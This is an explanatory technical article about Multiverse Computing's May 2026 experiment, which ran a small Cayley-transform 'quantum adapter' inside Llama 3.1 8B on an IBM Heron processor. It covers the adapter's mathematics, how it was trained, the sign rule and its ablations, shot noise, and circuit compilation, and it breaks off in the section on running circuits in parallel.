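# Multiverse Computing's quantum adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, run on an IBM quantum computer (May 2026)

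## What Multiverse Computing announced, and the concepts behind it

In May 2026 Multiverse Computing, a software company in San Sebastián in Spain's Basque Country, reported that it had added a small trained component, called a quantum adapter, to a widely used language model and computed the adapter on a quantum processor while the model generated text. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which anyone can download and which has about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The processor was ibm_basquecountry, a 156-qubit IBM Heron r2 chip. Borja Aizpurua and his colleagues Singh, Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and Orús uploaded a preprint on 7 May, and the company published its own account, *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026), on 11 May. The adapter added 6,144 parameters, less than one for every million in Llama. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the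 next word, and lower is better. On WikiText, a standard test made of Wikipedia articles, the model's perplexity fell by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752.

Multiverse Computing presents the run as a feasibility test and does not claim quantum advantage, which means a quantum computer doing something that no classical computer can match in practice. It instead claims "quantum enhancement", meaning a measured improvement in a model that contains a quantum circuit, and believes this is the first for a widely used language model of this size. The company added the quantum adapter alongside Llama's original weights, all of which stayed in place unchanged. The opening statement in its post, that a quantum circuit "replaced" a portion of Llama, is therefore not quite accurate.

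The computer is in San Sebastián, the company's home city. According to IBM's *How the Basque Country became a leader in quantum computing*, it was inaugurated on 14 October 2025 and is the first IBM Quantum System Two in Europe. System Two is the name of the whole installation around the chip. The Basque Government has an interest in both the computer and the company. It helps to lead BasQ, the public programme that brought the computer to the city, and Multiverse Computing (2026) disclosed in July that one of the government's funds has committed money to the company's latest financing round.

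### The company and its "quantum-inspired" software

Multiverse Computing earns most of its money from work that doesn't involve quantum hardware. It started in 2019 with quantum software for finance, according to *Towards Intelligent Quantum Computers*, a set of slides from June 2026 by the preprint's first author, Aizpurua Altuna. Its main product now is CompactifAI, which shrinks language models so that they need less memory and energy. *Multiverse Computing targets a $570m Series C at a $1.7bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the financing round as a bet on this compression business.

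CompactifAI uses tensor networks to compress language models. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and a tensor network replaces one such table with several smaller ones that multiply together to give roughly the original. Physicists use the technique to describe systems of many interacting quantum particles, where the full table would be far too big to store. Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2024), in *CompactifAI*, illustrate it with a matrix of 216 by 216, or 46,656 numbers. They split it into three pieces containing a total of 72χ + 36χ² numbers, where χ, the bond dimension, determines how much detail is kept. With χ at 10, the total is 4,320 numbers, about 9% of the original. A short round of retraining then recovers some of the accuracy lost in compression.

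The method, combined with storing many of the numbers at lower precision, cut the memory needed for Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, from 27.1 to 2.1 gigabytes. Tomut and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 2 to 3%, although the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell further, from 23.05 to 17.74. They used eight Nvidia graphics processors and no quantum computer.

"Quantum-inspired" methods use mathematics from quantum physics but run on ordinary chips, whereas quantum computers prepare, manipulate and read out physical qubits. The company's research connects the two approaches. *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from outside the company, treats an earlier proposal by Aizpurua and colleagues, to replace weight matrices with a mix of quantum circuits and tensor networks, as an extension of CompactifAI.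 Both approaches can also appear in one product. Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* (September 2026) describes a coding model that the company pruned with a quantum-inspired method and then retrained partly on text from a hybrid model. The hybrid model's circuits ran on the San Sebastián machine and on a simulation of that machine's noise.

The May experiment belongs on the hardware side. CompactifAI had no part in the Llama result, since the team used the 8-billion-parameter model uncompressed.

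### How a language model predicts the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the computation again on the longer text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Inside the model, each token becomes an activation vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and, as the computation proceeds, more and more of its context. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. 32 successive transformer blocks adjust the vector, and a last step turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

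Most of the model's computation is multiplication by weight matrices. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. For example, inputs of 3 and 2 with weights of 0.5 and −1 give 3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −0.5. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model processes.

"Layer" can mean a whole transformer block or one of its parts. The part relevant here, the attention layer, moves information between tokens. The other main part, the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. The attention layer multiplies each token's activation vector by three weight matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "banks" in the sentence "The river burst its banks", the layer compares the query of "banks" with the keys of all the tokens so far. It gives each token a share based on how closely its key matches the query, and the shares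 add up to one. It then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, so if "river" has a share of 0.6, its value vector makes up 60% of the mix. A fourth matrix converts the mix into a correction, which the model adds to the vector for "banks". Llama runs several such comparisons side by side in each attention layer.

The value projection, v_proj in the code, is the matrix that produces the value vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B it maps 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so it holds about 4.2 million weights. The quantum adapter sits directly in front of the value projection in the seventh attention layer. Within that layer, it therefore changes only the content that passes from "river" to "banks", not how large a share "river" gets. Every later layer then works with slightly different vectors, so the final probabilities can shift.

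### Perplexity

To measure perplexity, researchers run a model over a text that already exists and record, at each position, the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. For a text of N words,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability of the i-th word given the words before it. In words, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability. The same number comes from multiplying all the probabilities, taking the N-th root and turning the result upside down.

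Suppose the text is "cats chase mice" and a model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four candidates at every step, always including the right one, would get the same score. If the probability of "mice" fell to 1/64 and the other two stayed the same, the perplexity would double to 8, so one badly predicted word can raise it a lot. The lowest and best possible perplexity is 1, which a model would get by giving every correct word a probability of 1.

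A perplexity of 8.877 means that Llama gave the actual next word a probability of about 11.3% on average, and a perplexity of 8.752 means about 11.4%. These averages are geometric means, the N-th root in the recipe above. Both perplexities come from calculations on ordinary computers, even though Multiverse Computing writes that the quantum processor did the whole adapter computation. Running a text as long as WikiText through the quantum machine would have cost too much.

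Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model answers questions correctly. A small improvement can come from better predictions of punctuation or common phrases as easily as from better knowledge of astronomy.

### Qubits, gates and measurement

The Basque Government's *DOSSIER BASQ* (2025) describes the qubit as the quantum equivalent of a bit. A bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Two qubits together have four amplitudes, for the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, but real numbers, positive or negative, are enough to follow this experiment. The squares of these real amplitudes always add up to one.

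Four amplitudes can hold four entries of an activation vector, but the squares of the amplitudes must add up to one. For example, the squares of the entries 2, −1, 2 and 4 add up to 25, so the vector's length is 5. Dividing each entry by 5 gives the amplitudes 0.4, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, whose squares add up to one. Physicists call this way of storing a list of numbers amplitude encoding. An ordinary computer has to store the length, 5, because the amplitudes don't record it.

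A gate is an operation on the qubits that multiplies the list of amplitudes by a matrix. The matrix must be unitary so that the squares still add up to one afterwards. If all its numbers are real, a unitary matrix is called orthogonal, and it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. For example, one such gate replaces the first two amplitudes, a and b, with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 and leaves the other two alone. It turns 0.4 and −0.2 into about 0.14 and 0.42, and the squares of the pair add up to 0.20 both before and after.

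For two qubits the matrix is 4 by 4, so an ordinary computer can get the same result with sixteen multiplications and a few additions. The quantum processor gets it by physically changing the state of the qubits, and the result is then difficult to read out.

The amplitudes can't be read directly. Measuring two qubits gives one of the four outcomes, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and destroys the original state. Each such run is called a shot. To estimate the amplitudes, the operator prepares the same state and runs the circuit thousands of times, counting the outcomes. If no gate is applied, 10,000 shots on the example state would give 00 about 1,600 times, 01 about 400 times, 10 about 1,600 times and 11 about 6,400 times. The square roots of those shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. These are estimates because the counts vary a little from one batch to the next.

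Measurement also loses the minus sign. Amplitudes of −0.2 and 0.2 both have a square of 0.04, so no number of shots can distinguish them in this kind of measurement. The signs that go into a gate do affect the counts, however. If the second entry had been 0.2 instead of −0.2, the gate above would have produced 0.42 and 0.14 instead of 0.14 and 0.42, and the outcome 00 would have come up in 18% of the shots rather than 2%. Losing the signs at measurement is a problem for a language model, because its activation vectors mix positive and negative numbers and the next weight matrix must be applied to the signed values. Anyone who puts a measured circuit inside such a model therefore has to get the signs from somewhere else.

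### Training took place on ordinary computers

Training sets a model's parameters by repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce text. The experiment used the quantum processor only during inference, and only for the quantum adapter.

The team trained the circuit classically and used quantum hardware only for inference, according to Aizpurua Altuna's slides. Some press coverage got this wrong. Live Science's headline, *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*, is contradicted by its own article, which says the training took place on a classical computer and quotes Aizpurua on the adapter, "which we train classically and then implement in quantum hardware". Adrien's *What an AI on a quantum chip delivers is spectacular* also wrongly refers to "partial training on a quantum computer".

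Only the quantum adapter's small circuits ran on IBM's 156-qubit processor. Live Science wrongly describes the whole hybrid, including Llama's original 8 billion parameters, as running there. Llama's frozen weights, which training left unchanged, stayed on ordinary hardware. That hardware did the rest of the computation for each token, sent the adapter's circuits to the IBM machine and received the measurement counts. All the adapter's parameters had their final values before the first of those circuits ran.

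## How the adapter works and how it was trained

The quantum adapter rotates small groups of entries in each token's activation vector, and Llama's seventh attention layer then applies the value projection to the result.

### From activation vector to value vector

The activation vector, x, has 4,096 entries. For every token, the computation has five steps:

1. Cut x into 1,024 slices of four neighbouring entries: entries 1 to 4, entries 5 to 8, and so on.
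2. Multiply each slice by its own 4 by 4 orthogonal matrix, called a block.
3. Take the absolute value of every entry in the result.
4. Give each entry the sign that the entry in the same position had in x.
5. Join the slices into one vector of 4,096 entries again and multiply it by the frozen value projection, which turns it into 1,024 entries.

As a formula,

$$y = W\big(|Qx| \odot \mathrm{sgn}(x)\big)$$

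where W is the value projection, y is the value vector and Q stands for all the blocks taken together. The term sgn(x) is a list with +1 for every positive entry of x and −1 for every negative one, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

The quantum processor performs step 2, and step 3 is a side effect of measurement, which loses the signs. Ordinary hardware does the rest.

Q is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with the blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Only 16,384 of its nearly 16.8 million positions can be nonzero. The adapter passes no information between slices, so the new value of entry 5 depends only on entries 5 to 8. The grouping is arbitrary, because nothing in Llama's design makes entry 5 more closely related to entry 6 than to entry 3,000.

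The value projection partly makes up for this, since each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all 4,096 entries. *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026), the company's follow-up from November, describes a quantum component that also splits the vector among small independent circuits. That component replaces whole transformer blocks, which leaves no original weight matrix there to combine the pieces, so trained "mixers" before and after the circuits combine them instead.

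The blocks are orthogonal, so they preserve each slice's length. Steps 3 and 4 also preserve it, unless an entry of x is exactly zero. Step 4 also prevents any entry from changing sign. The adapter can therefore only shift magnitude among a slice's four entries.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (Aizpurua, Lorén and colleagues, 2024), describes a simpler version of the adapter. The adapted layer is WU(x), where U is the block-diagonal orthogonal matrix, with no absolute values and no sign rule. The adapter can go on the input side of a weight matrix, the output side or both, and the only setting is the block size. The Llama run used the input side, which is the larger side of this matrix. An adapter on the output side would have acted on 1,024 entries and needed only 256 blocks.

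Because of the sign rule, the computation is no longer a plain matrix multiplication, so the adapter can't be merged into W. Without the rule, WQ would be a matrix of the same size as W, and anyone could compute it once, store it and discard the adapter.

### How six numbers define a block

Training adjusts each parameter slightly, up or down, independently of the others. The sixteen entries of a 4 by 4 orthogonal matrix can't be trained this way because they constrain one another. Changing just one would generally stop the matrix from preserving length, and no quantum gate could then implement it.

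The team therefore trained a different set of numbers and computed the orthogonal matrix from them with the Cayley transform, a formula that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1846. The "C" in CUA, the team's abbreviation for Cayley unitary adapter, comes from him. The formula starts from a skew-symmetric matrix K, meaning one in which every entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal:

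$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a & b & c \\ -a & 0 & d & e \\ -b & -d & 0 & f \\ -c & -e & -f & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries on the diagonal mirror themselves, so they have to be zero. The six letters can take any values at all. The block is then

$$Q = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the exponent −1 marks the inverse, the matrix that undoes a multiplication.

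To see why Q is orthogonal, write A for K/2 and let a superscript T mean that a matrix has been mirrored across its diagonal. A matrix is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, because the squared length of Qx is xᵀQᵀQx, which is then just xᵀx, the squared length of x. Skew-symmetry means that Aᵀ = −A, so mirroring turns I + A into I − A and vice versa. Mirroring also reverses the order of a product, which gives

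$$Q^{T} = (I - A)^{-1}(I + A)$$

and therefore

$$Q^{T}Q = (I - A)^{-1}(I + A)(I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$$

The order of the two middle factors doesn't matter, because their product is I − A² either way. Swapping them puts each factor next to its own inverse, so the whole product reduces to I. *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (2025) contains the same proof for matrices of any size.

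The proof requires I + A to have an inverse, which it always does. If it didn't, some nonzero vector v would satisfy v = −Av. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀv = −vᵀAv. Because A is skew-symmetric, vᵀAv equals its own negative and must be zero. Then vᵀv would also be zero, which is impossible for a nonzero vector. Any six values produced by training therefore give a valid gate.

The formula can't produce every orthogonal matrix. It yields only rotations, which have determinant 1, and not reflections, as *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023) points out for a classical method built on the same block-diagonal form. It can also approach rotations by exactly 180 degrees but never reach them. Neither gap seems to matter much. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025) cites several experimental studies in which the restriction to rotations didn't hurt performance.

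That paper identifies computing the inverse as a more serious drawback, because it is slow and numerically unstable for large matrices. Inverting a 4 by 4 matrix takes little computation, so the problem hardly arises for the Llama adapter.

The group had previously built its gates with a different method, the matrix exponential, in *Classical Neural Networks on Quantum Devices via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (Aizpurua, Singh and Orús, 2025). In that work too, they found no sign that leaving out reflections hurt accuracy. They chose real matrices for simplicity and numerical stability, though they expected complex ones to be more expressive. Real matrices also suit Llama because its activations and weights are real numbers.

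Setting all six parameters to zero gives Q = I. The absolute values and signs then recombine to give exactly x, so the layer behaves as if the adapter weren't there. Aizpurua and colleagues (2024) describe this as the starting point of training, so that any later difference from the original model comes from what the adapter has learned.

### Counting the parameters

A skew-symmetric matrix with n rows has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, one for each pair of coordinates. A 4 by 4 block therefore has 4 × 3/2 = 6, and 1,024 blocks have 6,144 parameters. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* gives the classical formula d(d/r − 1)/2 for a vector of d entries and r blocks, which also comes to 6,144.

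The team also gives the number of parameters per block as n(n − 1)/2, but elsewhere uses n for the number of qubits. The formula is correct only if n is the size of the matrix. Setting n = 2 for two qubits would give one parameter per block and 1,024 in total. The matrix for q qubits has 2^q rows, so the correct count per block is 2^q(2^q − 1)/2, which is six for two qubits and 28 for three.

The adapter is small because it splits the vector into slices of four entries. Larger blocks need more parameters because they connect more pairs of entries. A single block covering all 4,096 entries would need 4,096 × 4,095/2 parameters, or about 8.4 million, twice as many as the value projection has.

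### A worked example

Suppose that training has set a to 0.2 in one block and left the other five parameters at zero. Only the first two coordinates are then involved. For these,

$$I + \tfrac{1}{2}K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.01}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The other factor, I − K/2, happens to be the same as this last matrix without the 1/1.01. Multiplying the two gives

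$$Q = \frac{1}{1.01}\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & -0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.980 & -0.198 \\ 0.198 & 0.980 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a rotation by about 11.4 degrees. In general, a single nonzero parameter a rotates its pair of coordinates by 2 arctan(a/2), which is almost exactly a radians when a is small (0.2 radians is 11.5 degrees). The formula includes the halves so that small parameters can be read as angles in radians.

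For the slice (3, 1, −2, 1), the new first entry is 0.980 × 3 − 0.198 × 1, or about 2.743, and the second is 0.198 × 3 + 0.980 × 1, or about 1.574. The last two entries stay the same, so the block sends the slice to about (2.743, 1.574, −2, 1). The squares add up to 15 before and after. Measurement would return the sizes 2.743, 1.574, 2 and 1, and restoring the input's signs turns the 2 back into −2, so in this case the sign rule gives exactly the right answer.

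The sign rule gives the wrong result when the first two entries are 0.1 and 1. The true first output is (0.99 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1)/1.01 = −0.1, and the second is exactly 1. Because the input's first entry was positive, the sign rule returns +0.1 instead, and the slice leaves the adapter unchanged.

### Why the signs need a rule

The rule fails when a rotation changes an entry's sign, which happens to entries that are small compared with the others in their slice. In the block above, if both entries are positive, the rule gets the first entry's sign wrong when that entry is less than about a fifth of the second. If the pair pointed in a random direction, the first entry would change sign about 6% of the time.

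The rule also makes the output jump. If the second entry stays at 1 and the first goes from −0.001 to +0.001, the true first output barely changes, from −0.199 to −0.197. Under the sign rule, it goes from −0.199 to +0.197, because the input has crossed zero even though the true output hasn't.

An ordinary computer could find the correct signs by multiplying the slice by Q, but this would also give it the sizes, making the quantum processor unnecessary.

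In their 2025 work on image classification, Aizpurua and colleagues recovered the signs by full state tomography. This means repeatedly preparing the same state and measuring it in different ways until the results determine all the amplitudes, except for one overall sign that has no physical effect. They wrote that the method "is not expected to scale". It also reduced accuracy slightly. A network with added six-qubit gates classified 94.7% of small images of handwritten digits correctly when an ordinary layer computed the gates, and 93.6% when a noise-free simulation of the quantum circuits and tomography computed them. They attributed the difference to small errors in preparing and reconstructing the states.

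Amoussou and colleagues avoid the problem in the November design, where the entries of the activation vector set the angles of gates and the circuit's outputs are expectation values. These are averages of measurements whose outcomes count as +1 or −1, so they can be negative. A trained table of weights then combines them into the output, but this table accounts for roughly 90% of the component's 145,281 trainable parameters. The May adapter has no trained table like this, which is partly why it could be so small.

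The case for the sign rule rests on an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. The team ran it on SmolLM2, an open model with 135 million parameters, after compressing it to about 95 million with CompactifAI. It put adapters in nine layers and measured perplexity on WikiText:

| Variant | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Compressed model without adapters | 35.31 |
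| Signs dropped, exact sizes | 42.47 |
| Signs dropped, sizes estimated from simulated shots | 41.49 |
| Input signs restored, exact sizes | 35.05 |
| Input signs restored, 1,024 simulated shots | 35.83 |
| Input signs restored, 2,048 simulated shots | 35.22 |
| Input signs restored, 4,096 simulated shots | 35.14 |
| Input signs restored, 8,192 simulated shots | 35.10 |
| Input signs restored, 16,384 simulated shots | 35.07 |
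| Full trained adapter | 34.86 |

Dropping the signs raises perplexity by about 20%, many times more than any gain from the adapter. Restoring the input's signs brings perplexity slightly below the starting value. When the sizes are estimated from 1,024 shots, the model does worse than it did without adapters. With 8,192 shots, the number used on the real processor, perplexity comes within 0.05 of the value from the exact computation.

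The last row needs interpretation because the full adapter also uses the sign rule. The most likely difference from the 35.05 result is that the team trained the full adapter with the rule already in place, so its parameters could adapt to it. The team writes that it trained the blocks on the computation as it actually runs, including the signs, but doesn't explain how the two rows differ.

The team calls the rule "empirically motivated", and there is no argument that an output should have the sign of the input in the same position. The rule can work because the rotations are moderate. In the trained Llama adapter, the team found that the component that leaves vectors unchanged had a weight of 0.953, compared with 1 in an untrained adapter. Rotating every slice by about 18 degrees would give roughly that weight. If the slices pointed in random directions, such rotations would flip the sign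 of about one entry in ten, mostly small entries, where a wrong sign does less damage.

This is a rough estimate, and real activations don't point in random directions. The published ablation covers only the compressed SmolLM2. The team reports no version of the Llama adapter with 4 by 4 blocks and the correct signs, so we don't know how much the sign rule hurts performance there.

### Choosing the layer

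Each of Llama's 32 transformer blocks has seven weight matrices that could take an adapter, four in the attention layer and three in the feed-forward layer. The team ranked these sites by a score that combines several measures. One is how well the weight matrix suits a block-diagonal orthogonal matrix. Another is the size of the gradient before training, which indicates how strongly the adapter's first small changes affect the model's loss. The score also includes a "projection norm" and a "captured energy fraction", which seem to measure how much of a useful change fits into such a restricted matrix. It penalises sites near the beginning or end of the model.

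Value projections in layers 1 to 16 ranked near the top, along with two of the feed-forward matrices. For Llama, the team then profiled about 10 to 15 candidate layers more closely. They removed transformer blocks and replaced weights with random ones to estimate how much the model depends on a given layer.

Adapting several of the alternative sites in the middle of the model made perplexity on WikiText worse, while the value projection in layer 7 was one of the few sites that improved it. This is a little surprising, because an adapter that starts as the identity can't damage the model before training. If the other adapters also started that way, training must have changed them in a way that didn't help on WikiText. The team concludes that a badly placed adapter "can damage the model" and credits the ranking with avoiding this.

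The team compared candidate sites by their performance on WikiText, and its headline result is also a WikiText score. Its description of the method mentions no separate text for choosing the site. If it used the same text for both, the 1.4% gain belongs to a site selected for doing well on that text, and an adapter in a typical layer would do worse or even harm the model. The selection doesn't make the measurement wrong, but the figure shouldn't be read as what 6,144 parameters of this kind generally achieve.

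### The training loss

Training changed only the 6,144 numbers in the K matrices, but every step also used the frozen weights. The software ran a batch of text through the whole model, compared the predictions with the actual next words and computed a loss, a single number that is lower for better predictions. It then worked backwards from the last layer to the seventh to calculate how a slight increase in each adapter parameter would change the loss, and moved each parameter in the direction that would lower the loss. Llama's weights were in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, while the adapter's parameters were in 64-bit precision.

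The loss has two parts:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{KD} + 2.0\,L_{CE}$$

The second term, L_CE, is the cross-entropy, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The adapter was therefore trained directly to lower perplexity, the measure used in the headline result, although on different text.

The KD in the first term, L_KD, stands for knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained to match the predictions of another, called the teacher. The teacher's predictions provide more information than the actual next word alone, because they give a probability for every possible word, including plausible ones that didn't occur. L_KD is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical.

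Before comparing the two sets of probabilities, the software flattens them by dividing the underlying scores by a "temperature" of 1.5. If a teacher gave three words 80%, 15% and 5%, the flattened values would be about 67%, 22% and 11%, so the less likely words count for more. The team gave cross-entropy a coefficient of 2.0 and distillation a coefficient of 0.1.

### The training text

The corpus had 2 billion tokens from public datasets. The largest share, 38%, came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. English Wikipedia supplied 22% and DCLM-Edu, another filtered web collection, 20%. The remaining fifth consisted of these smaller sets:

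- 7% smoltalk and 3% UltraChat-200K, both collections of chat conversations
- 4% FineMath and 2% Infi-MM-WebMath, for mathematics
- 2% Cosmopedia v2, which consists of machine-written educational texts
- 1% SQuAD and 1% BoolQ, which are questions about Wikipedia passages

The Wikipedia share amounts to some 440 million tokens, so a good part of the training text resembles WikiText.

The team trained Llama's adapters on one pass through the corpus, using sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of about 128 sequences, or roughly half a million tokens per batch. (The team calls 4,096 the model's native context length, but Llama 3.1 can handle about 128,000 tokens.) The run took about 3,800 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move per step, rose gradually to its full value over the first 500 steps. The team trained SmolLM2's adapters on three passes through the same corpus,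 in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The adapter's 6,144 parameters were trained on two billion tokens, or about 325,000 tokens per parameter. An adapter this small can pick up broad regularities, such as the style and formatting of the most common kinds of text in its training data, but it can't memorise passages to any useful extent.

### The missing teacher

The team trained the adapters for SmolLM2, the smaller model, using the original, uncompressed SmolLM2 as a teacher. The original has a much better perplexity than the compressed version (24.10 against 35.31), so the adapters could learn from it. For Llama, the team lists the corpus, number of passes, batch size, sequence length and warm-up steps, but doesn't name a teacher.

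Taken literally, the description would make SmolLM2 the teacher for Llama too, which is hard to believe. SmolLM2 is about sixty times smaller and far weaker, and it uses a different vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, compared with Llama's 128,000. Because the two models assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, the distillation term couldn't compare them without extra steps that the team doesn't mention.

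The unmodified Llama is a more plausible teacher. Aizpurua and colleagues described this type of adapter in a 2024 paper as learning by distillation "from the original model", and the team used Llama uncompressed, so the original model and the base model are the same. The distillation term would then have had a different effect than it did for SmolLM2. It would start at zero, because the adapted model and its teacher would make identical predictions, and any change to the adapted model's predictions would raise it. The term would therefore weakly constrain the adapted model to stay close to the original, and everything the adapter learned would come from the cross-entropy on the corpus. The team may also have left distillation out for Llama, in which case the adapter would still have learned only from the cross-entropy, but without this constraint.

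## How the computation ran on the IBM machine

For every token, the ordinary hardware running Llama had to wait partway through the seventh transformer block for measurement counts from the quantum processor before it could compute the value vector.

### One slice on two qubits

Take the slice (3, 1, −2, 1) from the worked example again, with the block that rotates its first two entries by about 11.4 degrees. The computation goes as follows:

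1. An ordinary computer calculates the slice's length, √15 or about 3.873, and stores it along with the four signs.
2. It divides each entry by the length, which gives 0.775, 0.258, −0.516 and 0.258.
3. The quantum processor resets two qubits and prepares a state with these four amplitudes.
4. It applies the block as a gate, and the amplitudes become 0.708, 0.406, −0.516 and 0.258.
5. It measures both qubits. The outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of about 0.501, 0.165, 0.267 and 0.067.
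6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has 8,192 shots. The expected counts are about 4,108, 1,353, 2,185 and 546.
7. The ordinary computer turns the counts back into a slice.

The formula for the last step is

$$\hat{y}_k = \mathrm{sgn}(x_k)\,\lVert x\rVert\,\sqrt{\frac{c_k}{N}}$$

where c_k is the count for the k-th outcome, N is the number of shots, ‖x‖ is the stored length and sgn(x_k) is the stored sign of the k-th entry. For the first entry, the square root of 4,108/8,192 is 0.708, and multiplying by 3.873 gives 2.743. The expected counts for all four outcomes give (2.743, 1.574, −2, 1), the same as the exact calculation.

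Aizpurua described the same order to Live Science, with encoding first and the adapter second. The slice of the activation vector is what gets encoded, and the trained parameters come in with the gate in step 4. The article's bracketed insertion in his quote wrongly gives "the parameters" as what is encoded first.

Amplitude encoding could fit all 4,096 entries of Llama's activation vector into 12 qubits. However, as Amoussou and colleagues explain, the number of successive steps needed to prepare such a state grows in proportion to the number of entries, so a vector this long would need a circuit far too deep for current hardware. A slice of four entries needs only a short preparation, but the vector has 1,024 such slices.

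### How precise the measured values are

The variation in the counts from one batch of shots to the next is called shot noise, and even a perfect quantum processor would have it. If an outcome has probability p, its measured share after N shots has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The adapter needs the square root of the share, and a small change in the share changes its square root by 1/(2√p) times as much. The standard deviation of the estimated amplitude is therefore

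$$\sigma \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{N}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

With 8,192 shots, the upper limit is about 0.0055. Multiplying by the slice's length turns the errors in the amplitudes into errors in the entries:

| Entry | Exact size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.743 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 1.574 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.021 |

The errors are all about the same size, so the relative error is larger for smaller entries. It is typically about 0.5% for the first entry and about 2% for the last. Together, the four errors turn the slice by about half a degree, compared with the block's rotation of 11.4 degrees. On any single token, this noise would hide a learned rotation of only half a degree.

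The approximation fails for very small amplitudes. An outcome with an amplitude below about 0.011 is expected less than once in 8,192 shots, so it often doesn't occur and its entry comes back as practically zero.

Halving shot noise takes four times as many shots. In the SmolLM2 ablation, perplexity with 1,024 simulated shots was 0.78 higher than with exact sizes. The excess fell to 0.17 at 2,048 shots, 0.09 at 4,096, 0.05 at 8,192 and 0.02 at 16,384. After the first doubling, each further one roughly halved the excess, as expected if the excess grows with the square of the shot noise. Doubling from 8,192 to 16,384 shots lowered perplexity by only 0.03. These results are only a rough guide to Llama, which is much larger and has a single adapter.

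### The compiled circuit

A quantum processor can perform only a few kinds of gate directly. Software called a transpiler translates everything else into these native gates, much as a compiler translates a program into instructions for an ordinary chip. For one slice, the preparation and the block together became 24 native gates:

- 12 SX gates, each of which rotates one qubit by a fixed quarter turn.
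- 9 RZ gates, which change the phase between a qubit's two amplitudes by an adjustable angle. The control electronics do this by shifting the phase of later pulses, so these gates take no time.
- 3 CZ gates, which act on both qubits and reverse the sign of the amplitude for 11.

The three CZ gates are the only gates that connect the two qubits. One is enough to prepare any two-qubit state, and the other two are enough for any 4 by 4 rotation.

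The circuit has a depth of 19, meaning it runs in 19 successive steps, and gates on different qubits can run during the same step. The qubits have to keep their state until the last step. On this processor, a qubit typically takes about 252 microseconds to lose its energy and about 182 microseconds to lose its phase. The team describes the circuit as well within these limits.

The circuits for all slices use the same pattern of gates and differ only in the angles of the RZ gates. These angles depend on both the slice and the trained block, so the software has to produce new circuits for every token. An ordinary computer does far more arithmetic to compile a circuit than the sixteen multiplications the circuit performs.

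The gates and the measurement also introduce errors. The median error rates on the San Sebastián processor were about 0.025% for an SX gate, 0.18% for a CZ gate and 0.68% for reading out one qubit. Over the whole circuit, these add up to a chance of about 0.8% per shot of a gate error and about 1.4% of a readout error, so roughly one shot in 46 is faulty.

Taking more shots doesn't remove these errors, because the errors shift the counts in a consistent direction. Misreadings move counts from common outcomes to rare ones. If 0s and 1s are equally likely to be misread, the measured probability of 11 in the example rises from 0.067 to about 0.069, and the last entry is reconstructed as about 1.015 instead of 1. The reconstruction formula doesn't correct for this, but the shift is smaller than that entry's shot noise. Errors are manageable here because the circuit is short, but they increase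 steeply in circuits with more qubits.

### Packing 64 slices into one circuit

A single two-qubit circuit would leave 154 of the processor's 156 qubits idle, so the team computed 64 slices at a time on 128 qubits. A CZ gate works directly only between qubits that are connected on the chip, so an algorithm used the map of connections to select up to 64 connected pairs with no qubit in common. The transpiler then produced one circuit for all 64 pairs, with a depth of 23 and 192 CZ gates, three for each pair.

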